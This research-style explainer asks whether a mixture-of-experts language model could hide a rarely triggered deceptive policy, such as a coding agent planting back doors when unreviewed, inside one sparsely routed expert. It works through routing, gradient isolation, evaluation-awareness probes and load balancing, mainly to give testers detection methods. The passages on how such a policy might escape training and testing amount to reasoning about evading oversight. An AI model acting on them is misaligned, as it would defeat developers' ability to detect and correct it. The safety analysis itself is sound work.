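# Could a mixture-of-experts model confine a rarely used misaligned policy to one expert?

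## How sparse expert routing works, and what isolation would mean

A mixture-of-experts language model has many more parameters than it uses on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Like other large language models, it is a transformer, a neural network made of stacked layers that predicts the next token in a text. Each layer of an ordinary, dense transformer contains one feed-forward network, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in its place, called *experts*. A small learned map, the *router*, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Developers use this design because it saves computation. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues reported in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) that each token in Mixtral 8x7B has access to 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion.

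The unused parameters may worry anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe. A *misaligned policy* is a consistent way of acting towards goals the developers did not intend, including deceiving them, rather than a single bad answer. For example, a coding agent might work as asked for months but plant a back door whenever its input shows that nobody will review the change. Suppose such a policy is active only in a *narrow context*, a rare kind of input like that one, and the parameters behind it sit in an expert that the router selects there and almost nowhere else. Ordinary training would seldom change that expert, and ordinary testing would seldom run it.

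### One layer, step by step

A transformer represents each token at each layer by a vector, the *hidden state* $h$. In gpt-oss-20b, one of two open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this vector has 2,880 entries. A layer first applies attention, which reads the hidden states of the token and of earlier tokens and adds what it gathers to $h$. Then the experts come in:

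1. The router multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $W$, which gives one score per expert, $s = Wh$. Training fits this matrix jointly with the rest of the network, as *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) explains.
2. *Top-k routing* keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The others do not run on this token.
3. The layer converts the scores of the selected experts into *gate weights* $g_i$, which are positive numbers.
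4. Each selected expert $E_i$ processes the same hidden state and returns a vector of the same length.
5. The layer multiplies each of these vectors by its gate weight and sums them.
6. The layer adds the sum to the hidden state, and the next layer starts from the result.

Written as one equation, with $T(h)$ for the set of selected experts and leaving out the normalization that usually precedes the router, this is

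$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in T(h)} g_i\,E_i(h).$$

Models differ in step 3. Mixtral and gpt-oss apply a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to one) to the selected scores only. OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), applies it to the scores of all experts and then keeps the selected entries. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and the top two run, the first method gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The second gives 0.61 and 0.22, with the remaining 0.17 assigned to the two experts that did not run. DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) passes each score through a sigmoid, then divides each selected expert's result by the sum of the selected results.

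An expert can make the top $k$ and still barely change the hidden state, because its gate weight is small or its output vector is close to zero. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) therefore measured an expert's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, $g_i\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$.

The model routes each token separately at every layer, and nothing in the procedure assigns a whole sentence, topic or conversation to an expert. A hundred-token reply from a model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers therefore involves 4,800 separate selections. In the sixteenth of Mixtral's 32 layers, Jiang and colleagues found that two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert in 24 to 28 percent of cases, depending on the kind of text. That is more than the 12.5 percent expected from random assignment, but most neighboring tokens still had different first-choice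 experts.

Within a layer, all tokens pass through the same attention weights, whichever experts process them afterwards. These weights are a small part of the model (0.64 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters in gpt-oss-20b, by OpenAI's count), but they move information between tokens, which experts can't do because each expert operates on one token's hidden state at a time. If a behavior depends on something forty tokens back, attention has to bring that information forward before a router or an expert can use it.

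The table below gives the sizes of five widely studied models. The number of experts, the number selected and most layer counts come from the developers' reports, including *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025); OLMoE's layer count comes from Herbst and colleagues. An expert's *traffic share* is the fraction of tokens for which the router selects it. The second-to-last column gives the share each expert would have if the router spread tokens evenly, which is $k$ divided by the number of experts.

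| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Even traffic share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | Jiang and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 of 61 | 256 | 8, plus 1 shared | 3.1% | DeepSeek |

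The shared expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes every token, so it cannot be a rarely selected expert. Some newer models also have a shared expert. Gemma-4-26B-A4B selects 8 of 128 experts and adds a shared one, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B selects 8 of 256 experts plus a shared one in each of 40 layers, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026).

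Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 12 of layer 5 and expert 12 of layer 6 share only a number. Qwen3-30B-A3B contains 6,144 distinct experts, and DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 besides the shared ones. Each expert in these models is small and consists of three matrices. Multiplying out their dimensions gives about 176 million parameters for one Mixtral expert and 4.7 million for one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen expert is roughly one part in 6,500 of the 30.5 billion parameters that Qwen lists for the whole model.

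### The mixture of 1991

The word "expert" comes from an older design, in which it meant something much larger. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several complete networks side by side. Every expert received the input and produced a whole answer $o_i$. A gating network read the same input and gave each expert a probability $p_i$, and a random draw with those probabilities determined which expert's answer the system returned. For a desired answer $d$, the expected error was

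$$E = \sum_i p_i\,\lVert d - o_i\rVert^2.$$

Their test problem was to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. The reported runs used a logarithmic variant of the error, which performed better. Some experts specialized in one pair of similar vowels and others in the second pair. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended with effectively zero probability of being chosen on any input.

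In a system of this kind a deceptive component can be a literal part of the model. The system's distribution over answers is $P(y \mid x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,P_i(y \mid x)$, and one of the $P_i$ could be a complete deceptive predictor with its own weight $p_i$. The derivatives show what training would do to it. Writing $z_i$ for the gate's score for expert $i$, the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* give

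$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(\lVert d - o_i\rVert^2 - E\right).$$

If the deceptive component imitates the honest ones on every training case, its error equals the average, so the derivative is zero and the component keeps its weight. The correction to the component's own output is also proportional to $p_i$, so training changes the component slowly on inputs where the gate gives it a tiny probability.

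None of this carries over directly to Mixtral or DeepSeek-V3. A modern expert outputs a vector that is added to one token's hidden state partway through the network, rather than an answer. All $k$ selected experts contribute at once, so an expert's gate weight is not the probability that the model will use that expert's output alone. Jacobs and colleagues argued against using a weighted sum of experts. When the error compares the desired output with a blend, each expert has to cancel the error left by the others, so changing one expert changes the target for all of them, and the system tends to use many experts on each case. Modern layers returned to the weighted sum but use top-k routing to limit how many experts contribute. An expert's effect therefore depends on the other experts selected with it and on how later layers process the result.

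For a single token, Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts at each of 32 layers, which gives about $2 \times 10^{46}$ complete routes through the layers. These routes overlap heavily, they all use the same attention weights, and no gate assigns a probability to a whole route, so it is hard to treat each route as a separate predictor, as the older picture would require. An argument that starts from "the model is a mixture with some weight on a deceptive component" may still be useful as an abstract description of a model's behavior, but it gives no reason to identify that weight with any expert's gate weight or traffic share.

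### Why a rarely selected expert looks like a hiding place

A weaker form of the worry still holds because of how gradients flow. When the router does not select an expert for a token, that expert's output does not enter the computation, so the gradient of the loss on that token is exactly zero for all of the expert's parameters. Jacobs and colleagues saw this locality as an advantage, because learning one kind of case changes only the chosen experts and the gating network and so does not interfere with another. If pretraining had left a misaligned policy in an expert, and later safety training contained no inputs on which the router selects that expert, the same locality would protect the policy, because the expert's parameters would receive no gradient from that training.

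A dense model offers some of this protection too. A neuron that stays near zero on a token receives little gradient from it, and dense models can hold behaviors that appear only on rare inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that isn't selected for a token receives no gradient from it, which protects a block of millions of parameters at once.

This protection is incomplete. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks weights a little at each step whether or not a token reached them. This matters little over a short run. At DeepSeek's weight decay of 0.1 and the learning rate from the end of its pretraining, the shrinkage is less than one part in a million per step. Changes to the shared parts of the model matter more. Ordinary training tokens keep changing the attention weights and the router, which can change the hidden states that reach the expert and when the router selects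 it, even if the expert's own weights stay frozen.

The requirement that an expert be rarely selected is hard to meet. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert with an even share of traffic would process 62,500 of every million tokens. Only an expert far below that share could escape ordinary training, and developers try to prevent such low shares with *load balancing*, which means any training method that pushes experts towards equal shares of traffic.

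In any architecture, an evaluation that never includes the narrow context will miss a policy confined to it. A mixture-of-experts design helps the tester here. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) points out that routing is directly observable. Someone with access to the weights can therefore record every selection during a test suite and list the experts that were never used. This isn't possible for a dense layer, where the whole feed-forward network runs on every token.

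### Four conditions for isolation

*Isolation* means that a behavior depends on particular experts that the router selects in the narrow context and seldom outside it. This definition combines several claims, and it helps to check them separately because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for all.

The first is about selection. The router has to pick the expert in the narrow context and seldom elsewhere, and how seldom depends on how rare the context is. Suppose the context makes up one token in a million, and the router selects the expert on 90 percent of those tokens and only 1 percent of all others. The expert looks highly specific, but it processes about 11,000 ordinary tokens for every narrow-context one, so ordinary text would dominate its training. A rate low enough to identify the expert may be far too high to keep ordinary text from shaping it. The same check should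 measure the length of the expert's contribution, since a selected expert can add little to the layer's output.

Isolation also requires that the parameters producing the behavior lie in the expert. A router might send all tokens about code deployment to one expert while attention and the experts in other layers produce the deception. Given two versions of a model, one with the behavior and one without, an investigator can swap only this expert's parameters. If the behavior moves with them, the expert contains it. A failed swap is weaker evidence, because an expert from one version may work poorly in the other. Checkpoints from a single training run make natural pairs for this test, and Muennighoff and colleagues released one for every 5,000 training steps of OLMoE. Outside investigators have no such checkpoints for most models.

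Isolation would also require necessity, meaning that removing the expert removes the behavior. Researchers can test this with *ablation*, which removes or replaces an expert's contribution. They need to compare the result with ablating other experts that the router selects on the same tokens, since damage almost anywhere might disrupt a long and careful deception. The model's other abilities in the narrow context should also survive. If a coding agent stops planting back doors because it can no longer write code, that is very little evidence about where the policy was.

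Sufficiency is probably the hardest condition to meet. It requires that selecting the expert on other inputs produce the behavior. *Forced routing* tests this by making the router select a given expert on inputs where it otherwise wouldn't. A positive result would be striking. If the behavior doesn't appear, the result is ambiguous, because an expert's output depends on the hidden state it receives, and on ordinary tokens that state may lack whatever the expert acts on.

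How well a behavior does on these tests depends on how the model implements it. The first possibility is a single expert, which can write to the hidden state of the tokens it processes. Attention in later layers can then carry what it wrote to later tokens. But an expert cannot, within one layer, plan a deception over several hundred tokens, phrase it and operate the tools, so those abilities have to come from the rest of the model. One expert could plausibly hold a switch, a change to the hidden state that makes later, shared components work toward a different goal. Herbst and colleagues similarly describe experts as subroutines that the model combines into larger computations. Such a switch might satisfy all four conditions, although most of the parameters that carry out the policy would lie elsewhere.

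With a set of experts spread across layers, the conditions apply to the set as a whole. Ablating one expert may do nothing if the others compensate, and forcing one may do nothing without the others. A search that tests experts one at a time can therefore miss the set completely, and the compute needed to test combinations grows quickly with their size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost 19 million pairs of experts and far more groups of three.

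The arrangement most likely to mislead is an expert that only amplifies a decision made earlier. In this case, attention and earlier layers have already written something like "act against the developers now" into the hidden state. The router selects the expert because of that component, and the expert strengthens it. Such an expert passes the selection test, and it may also pass the ablation test if the decision has no effect without the boost. Forcing ordinary tokens through the expert does nothing, because they carry no decision to amplify. Deleting the expert would stop the behavior but leave its source in place, and further training might connect that source to another expert.

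Whether an expert is a switch or an amplifier depends on what the hidden state contains just before the expert's layer. In both cases, the hidden state must already carry some trace of the narrow context, because a router that multiplies it by a fixed matrix can only select an expert using differences that earlier computation put there. A switch turns the information that the context is present into a change of aim, whereas an amplifier strengthens a change of aim that the hidden state already contains.

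## Checking whether a router could recognize the narrow context

A narrow context can cause the router to select an expert only if it shifts the hidden state in a direction that changes the router's scores. Expert $i$'s score is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of the router's matrix, $s_i = w_i \cdot h$, so two experts' scores differ by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot h$. Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same scores, and usually the same experts, whatever text they came from.

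Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turned this observation into a bound, their Proposition 1. Take a large set of hidden states and find the $r$ directions that account for most of their squared length (the leading singular vectors of the matrix whose rows are the hidden states). Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto those directions. Then for any two tokens $a$ and $b$ in the set,

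$$\lVert Wh_a - Wh_b\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_a-h_b)\rVert \;+\; \lVert W(I-\Pi)(h_a-h_b)\rVert .$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. On the right, $\lVert W\Pi\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions, and it multiplies the two tokens' difference along those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions. The proof splits $h_a - h_b$ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. If the last term is small, tokens that agree along the main directions must get similar scores.

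To check this, Wang and colleagues took 16 sequences of web text and compared all pairs of tokens at the middle layer of five models. In every model, pairs with close hidden states had close scores, while pairs with distant hidden states sometimes had distant scores and sometimes close ones. Their abstract describes similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the plots support only sufficiency, since tokens with quite different hidden states can go to the same expert.

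The last term of the bound matters more for a rare context than for ordinary text. A feature that appears on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to the overall variation, so it may lie outside the main directions, and the proposition doesn't rule out a router responding to it. These minor directions do affect which experts are selected. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 leading directions out of 2,048, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. A faint feature would therefore most easily bring in an expert at the lowest selected ranks, where gate weights are smallest.

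### Where the recognition happens

The router only takes dot products, so most of the computation that recognizes the context has to happen in attention and the earlier layers. For the coding agent that plants back doors, the evidence that nobody will review a change might be a line in a settings file, a missing reviewer's name and a remark a thousand tokens earlier. The layers before the router must combine these into a consistent direction in the hidden state. Other components can then use the same information, and so can an investigator who reads the hidden state.

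Features in the hidden state predict routing fairly well. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They used these features to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b selects, with a macro-F1 of 0.73 (an average over experts, where 1 is perfect). The features that predicted any one expert were mostly unrelated to each other, so an expert that responds to the narrow context would probably respond to other things too.

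In the earlier example, the router selects two of four experts, whose scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The last expert is selected only if its score exceeds 1.0, so a context feature that leaves the other scores unchanged must add more than 2.0 to it. If the feature is a unit vector $v$ present with strength $a$, it adds $a\,(w_4\cdot v)$, where $w_4$ is the expert's row of the router matrix. A strong feature that aligns poorly with this row may therefore raise the score less than a weak one that aligns well. Just past the threshold, the expert's gate weight jumps from zero to 0.27 under the method that Mixtral and gpt-oss use, so a tiny change in the hidden state can switch on the expert's whole contribution.

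The gap of 2.0 is for one token, and the gap varies across tokens. An isolated expert needs gaps wide enough to keep it out on ordinary text and a feature strong enough to overcome them in the narrow context. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed. For the router to select the expert on only one in 10,000 ordinary tokens, the average gap must be 3.7 standard deviations. For it to select the expert on 90 percent of narrow-context tokens, the feature must then reduce the gap by 5.0 standard deviations.

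The gaps between router scores may be smaller on strange inputs. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of their sequences, the routers' highest softmax probability fell, which suggests that the scores had moved closer together. But scrambled text is an extreme case, and the gaps may not shrink for a narrow context written in normal prose or code.

### Routing does respond to context

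Recent measurements show that routing depends on context in all but the early layers, contradicting the earlier conclusion in *OpenMoE* that it ignores context and follows token identity. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about code and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) also found that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not the middle ones. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared "bank" beside a river with "bank" in finance and found an overlap of only 14.3 percent at the first routing step, but this comparison covered only one word in one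 model.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran better-controlled experiments on six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. They first took about a thousand pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" used of luggage and "carries" used of sound, and asked whether the router picks more of the same experts when the word keeps its meaning. Since two random draws of $k$ experts from $N$ share $k^2/N$ on average, they corrected the number of shared experts $o$ for chance:

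$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

A score of 1 means identical selections and 0 means chance. In all six models, overlap was higher for pairs with the same meaning (p < 0.001). In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence the same and replaced the word, for instance "glorious" with either "splendid" or "notable". The closer synonym again led to more similar routing in every model (p < 0.0001). The differences were generally largest in the middle layers.

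These effects are reliable but small, mostly a few hundredths on the corrected scale. The model was also prompted to define the target word, which directs its computation to meaning and may have enlarged the difference. A word's sense is also an easier case than whether anyone will review a code change, because it matters for far more next-token predictions.

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that case, which held the emitted token fixed and compared the experts the model used while producing it. At the token that ends a Qwen model's message, the expert selections still identified which of ten competition problems the model had been working on, with less than 5 percent mixing between problems. In other comparisons, the routing also reflected the type of task and the amount of reasoning the model had been set to do. So information about the whole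 preceding text can reach the router, even at a token that is the same in every conversation.

Someone checking a model should record routing during generation as well as on prompts. Wang and colleagues tested the model Ling-mini on pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as requests to explain two different concepts in the same style. Expert use was almost identical while the model read the two prompts. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts didn't predict which.

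The gap was larger in gpt-oss-20b. In its deeper layers, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon went to nearly the same experts while the model read them, and their routing separated only as the model wrote its answer to the question. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single paragraph. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but its loss on completions rose substantially. They attribute this to these layers already preparing the opening words of the reply, which are much the same for every prompt. They didn't see a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a non-reasoning model. A test that logged routing only on prompts would have listed many of gpt-oss-20b's experts as idle, even though they matter as soon as the model starts writing.

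### Being tested and being unobserved

A deceptive policy might depend on either "I am being tested" or "nobody is watching". Researchers have studied the first judgment, which they call *evaluation awareness*, mostly with linear probes. A probe projects the hidden state onto one direction, and a router does the same for each expert, so a successful probe shows that the information is in a form a router could use. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random evaluation prompt as more evaluation-like than a random deployment prompt. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

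*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed each probe's direction by subtracting the average hidden state in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. It trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and compared them with baselines that included random directions and simple rules based on prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method to a range of model sizes.

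Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, using only 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the probes on real user requests and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. The two models they tracked through training already separated the two contexts before any fine-tuning, so a router could have had access to this distinction during pretraining. The models' replies were a poor indicator of what the probes detected. At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the rank correlation between probe scores and stated awareness stayed below 0.19.

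Numbers like these may reflect the format of benchmark questions more than any judgment about being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote ordinary user requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5 percent of them as evaluation and missed every conversational evaluation prompt. A second probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently, classified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests as evaluation and recognized all the conversational evaluation prompts. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because those conversational prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognize. The distinction between format and purpose matters a lot for isolation, because an expert that responds to benchmark format would run on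 any user's multiple-choice question.

The closest test of "nobody is watching" uses 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which ask a model to work out whether it is under developer oversight. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 open models in all and reports an AUROC of up to 0.86 for linear probes on these questions. The best layer was typically just before the middle of the network (median relative depth 0.46), so many later routers could use the signal. A probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of the questions, even though Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. But the labels separate evaluation-like from deployment-like text, and a deployed coding agent may know that a person reads every change it makes. Nobody seems to have shown that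 hidden states linearly encode the absence of oversight itself.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, got weaker results in a harder setting. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then used ten linear probes built on the original model to predict from earlier hidden states whether the sign would appear. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. Its scores were indistinguishable from chance on two of them, and on a third the prompt's opening word nearly determined the label.

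This low figure doesn't rule out a router that does better. The probes came from the model before its extra training and had no information about the sign, whereas training would fit a router together with the policy it routes to. Donnelly and colleagues could also change how often the sign appeared by adding one of these directions to the hidden states, which raised the rate from 5.0 to 40.8 percent on a set of harmful requests. The model evidently used something along that direction, although the probe that read it predicted poorly.

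Still, an AUROC that is respectable for a probe would be too low for a router that has to isolate an expert. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.86 means that the two groups lie 1.5 standard deviations apart. With this separation, a router that selected the expert on one ordinary token in 10,000 would select it on only 1.4 percent of narrow-context tokens. At the same rate on ordinary tokens, an AUROC of 0.98 would raise that to 21 percent, and reaching 90 percent would require an AUROC of about 0.9998. The comparison is rough because these studies scored whole prompts, while a router scores single tokens.

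These probes read hidden states, and it's a separate matter whether a given router gives any weight to the same direction. Anyone with the weights can check, if they can write examples of the suspected context:

1. Write matched inputs with and without the context, varying format independently.
2. Record the vectors that enter each router, during generation as well as on the prompt, and take the average difference $d$ at each layer.
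3. Compute $Wd$, which is the average change that the context makes to each expert's score.
4. Compare this change with the expert's usual gap to the lowest selected score.

If an expert's change regularly exceeds its gap, the context can cause the router to select it. Experts that fall slightly short also deserve attention, because a little more training could close the gap.

### Selection over a whole deception

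Suppose a deceptive reply takes 200 tokens, all of them must reach the expert, and each does so independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all 200 reach it is $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. A 50 percent chance would require a probability of about 0.997 per token.

The independence assumption is too pessimistic, because all 200 tokens share the same context. If the context signal either worked or failed for a whole reply, the chance would be 0.9. Real routing probably falls between these two cases. The context signal has to compete with the identity of each new token, and in Mixtral most neighboring tokens have different first-choice experts. Load balancing can also train a router to ignore directions that many tokens share. The signal may also fade. The probes of Donnelly and colleagues did best just before the model began to reason, and fell to around chance on two of the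 four datasets deeper into the reasoning.

A real policy may need far fewer selections, because attention can pass what an expert wrote at a single token on to later tokens. The text itself also sustains the policy, since after a coding agent has written the first half of a back door, ordinary next-token prediction favors the second half. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that a small subset of pivotal tokens disproportionately affects whether a chain of reasoning succeeds. That work concerned correct reasoning, but a lie may well depend on a few words too.

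Even weak recognition is useful if the policy needs very few selections to act. Assume again that selections are independent, with the router selecting the expert on 1.4 percent of narrow-context tokens and 0.01 percent of ordinary ones. At least one selection would then occur in 94 percent of 200-token replies in the narrow context and 2 percent of ordinary replies of the same length. A policy needing only one selection would therefore misfire often enough that a moderate test suite would probably catch it. A policy needing three would act in slightly more than half of the narrow-context replies and in roughly one ordinary reply in 760,000.

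That second arrangement is difficult for testers, but it requires attention or later layers to combine the three selections, so part of the recognition would again happen outside the expert. The estimated misfire rate is also probably too low, since ordinary tokens that resemble the context tend to occur together. A routing log that counts how often each expert runs within a single reply would show these clusters, but an overall traffic share would hide them.

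## How much traffic load balancing gives a rarely needed expert

Even if a router can detect a narrow context, it can reserve an expert for that context only if training lets the expert stay idle otherwise. Developers try to prevent idle experts during pretraining, and their methods differ in how strongly they enforce balance and over which tokens they measure it.

### Why routers collapse without balancing

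At the start of training, no expert is much better than another, and the router's choices depend on random initialization. The selected experts receive gradient and improve, so training raises the router's scores for them, while the others receive no gradient and fall further behind. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Demons in the Detail* that a few experts soon dominate the layer. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers don't usually learn to spread tokens evenly without an additional mechanism.

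While designing OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with and without a balancing loss. Without the loss, the router in the first layer initially sent all tokens to a single expert. It later sent some tokens to a second expert, but the other experts stayed almost unused. After only a few billion tokens, the model trained with the balancing loss was better at predicting both training and held-out text.

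The unused experts in that run can't have learned a misaligned policy, because an expert that never runs keeps roughly its random initial weights. Isolating a policy therefore requires an expert that processes enough tokens to learn it while still being rarely used, or one that learns it first and becomes rarely used later.

### The balancing loss and one idle expert

The standard remedy adds a second term to the training loss. For a layer with $N$ experts, it is

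$$L_{\text{bal}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of all selections in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the router's softmax probability for expert $i$, averaged over the batch. The $f_i$ sum to one, as do the $P_i$. With perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$ and the loss is 1. Some implementations use the traffic share as $f_i$ without dividing by $k$, which makes the loss $k$ times larger at the same weight.

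Suppose that one of 64 experts is completely idle, with $f_i = P_i = 0$, and the other 63 share the traffic equally. The loss is then

$$64 \times 63 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{63}\right)^2 = \tfrac{64}{63} \approx 1.016 .$$

OLMoE multiplies the balancing loss by 0.01, so the idle expert adds about 0.00016 to the training loss. An expert that gets half its even share of traffic adds a quarter of that, because the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall as long as $P_i$ follows $f_i$.

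Reserving an expert for a rare context would lower the average loss by less than the penalty of 0.00016. If the context makes up one token in a million, the expert would have to lower the loss on each of its tokens by about 160 to offset the penalty, but guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.8. Even a reduction of 1 per token, which is already large, would offset the penalty only for contexts more common than one token in 6,300.

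Training follows gradients, however, and doesn't compare totals. The selections behind $f_i$ are a hard choice with no useful derivative, so the balancing loss acts on the router only through the probabilities. For a batch of $T$ tokens and a loss weight $\alpha$, its derivative with respect to expert $i$'s score on token $t$ is

$$\frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_i(t)\Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j\,p_j(t)\Big),$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the softmax probability of expert $i$ on that token. For an idle expert the bracket is negative, so training raises its score. But the push is proportional to the expert's own probability, so an expert with a probability of 0.001 gets about a tenth of the push of one with 0.01. The loss therefore acts weakly on an expert that scores far below the rest, and more strongly on tokens where the expert narrowly misses selection. An expert reserved for a narrow context would probably gain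 traffic first from ordinary tokens that resemble the context.

This push may move the router more than its size suggests, because most of these models use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Even a small push can have an effect if it always points the same way.

Developers could increase the balancing loss's weight, but *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that this can harm the main task when the balancing gradients conflict with specialization. Lowering it also has limits. When Qiu and colleagues reduced the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 in a small model, its perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, where lower is better) fell from 8.167 to 8.154, but at 0.001 it rose to 8.159.

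### The bias method

DeepSeek balances DeepSeek-V3 mainly without a loss. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which the layer adds to the expert's score when it chooses the top $k$. The bias receives no gradient. After each training step, a simple rule changes it, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) writes as

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - f_i\right).$$

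An expert that gets less than its fair share of traffic gains $u$, and one that gets more loses $u$, whether the gap is 1 percent or 99 percent. A persistently idle expert therefore gains $u$ at every step, however low its scores are, while the push from the balancing loss weakens as the expert's probability approaches zero.

DeepSeek set $u$ to 0.001. The scores in DeepSeek-V3 lie between 0 and 1 because they come from a sigmoid, so an expert whose bias exceeds all the others by 1 outranks them on every token. An expert that stayed idle would reach that point in about 1,000 steps if the other biases didn't move. At the full batch size, that is 63 billion tokens, or less than half a percent of pretraining. In practice the expert would start to receive tokens much earlier.

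DeepSeek used this step size for the first 14.3 trillion tokens and then set it to zero for the last 500 billion. During that last stretch, the biases stayed fixed even if an expert's traffic fell. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more gradual schedule, which keeps the step at 0.001 during warm-up and then lowers it to zero along a cosine curve. Nine tenths of the way through the decay, the step is about 0.000024, so a newly idle expert would regain traffic about 40 times more slowly than at the full step. The report's reason for lowering the step is that constant updates can do harm once routing has mostly settled.

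Checking a particular model should therefore include the schedule as well as the method. Expert loads can also become less equal without a change in the schedule. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) fitted a coefficient to 20 OLMoE checkpoints that measures how strongly the router favors balance over the best match between token and expert. It rose from 14 to between 36 and 39 early in training, then fell from 27 to 9 between steps 400,000 and 1.2 million. The game-theoretic model behind the coefficient predicted expert loads no better than a simple adjusted softmax, so the coefficient is best read as a description of the trend. It suggests that traffic shares are less equal at the end of pretraining than in the middle.

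The bias method can get an expert selected without increasing its gate weight, which matters for isolation. DeepSeek computes gate weights from the original scores, without the bias. Suppose seven selected experts have scores of 0.5 and the eighth, selected only because of its bias, has a score of 0.01. Its gate weight is $0.01/3.51$, or about 0.3 percent. It would count as fully used in a traffic log while adding very little to the hidden state.

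The balancing loss doesn't fully close this gap either. If all the $f_i$ are equal, the loss is exactly 1 whatever the probabilities are, so it doesn't raise the gate weight of an expert that the router already selects often enough. But without a bias, the same score determines both whether an expert is selected and its gate weight, so the two can't diverge as much.

An investigator with access to the weights can look for experts that have both an unusually high bias and a small average gate weight on ordinary text. A badly trained expert would look the same, so that combination isn't evidence of a hidden policy.

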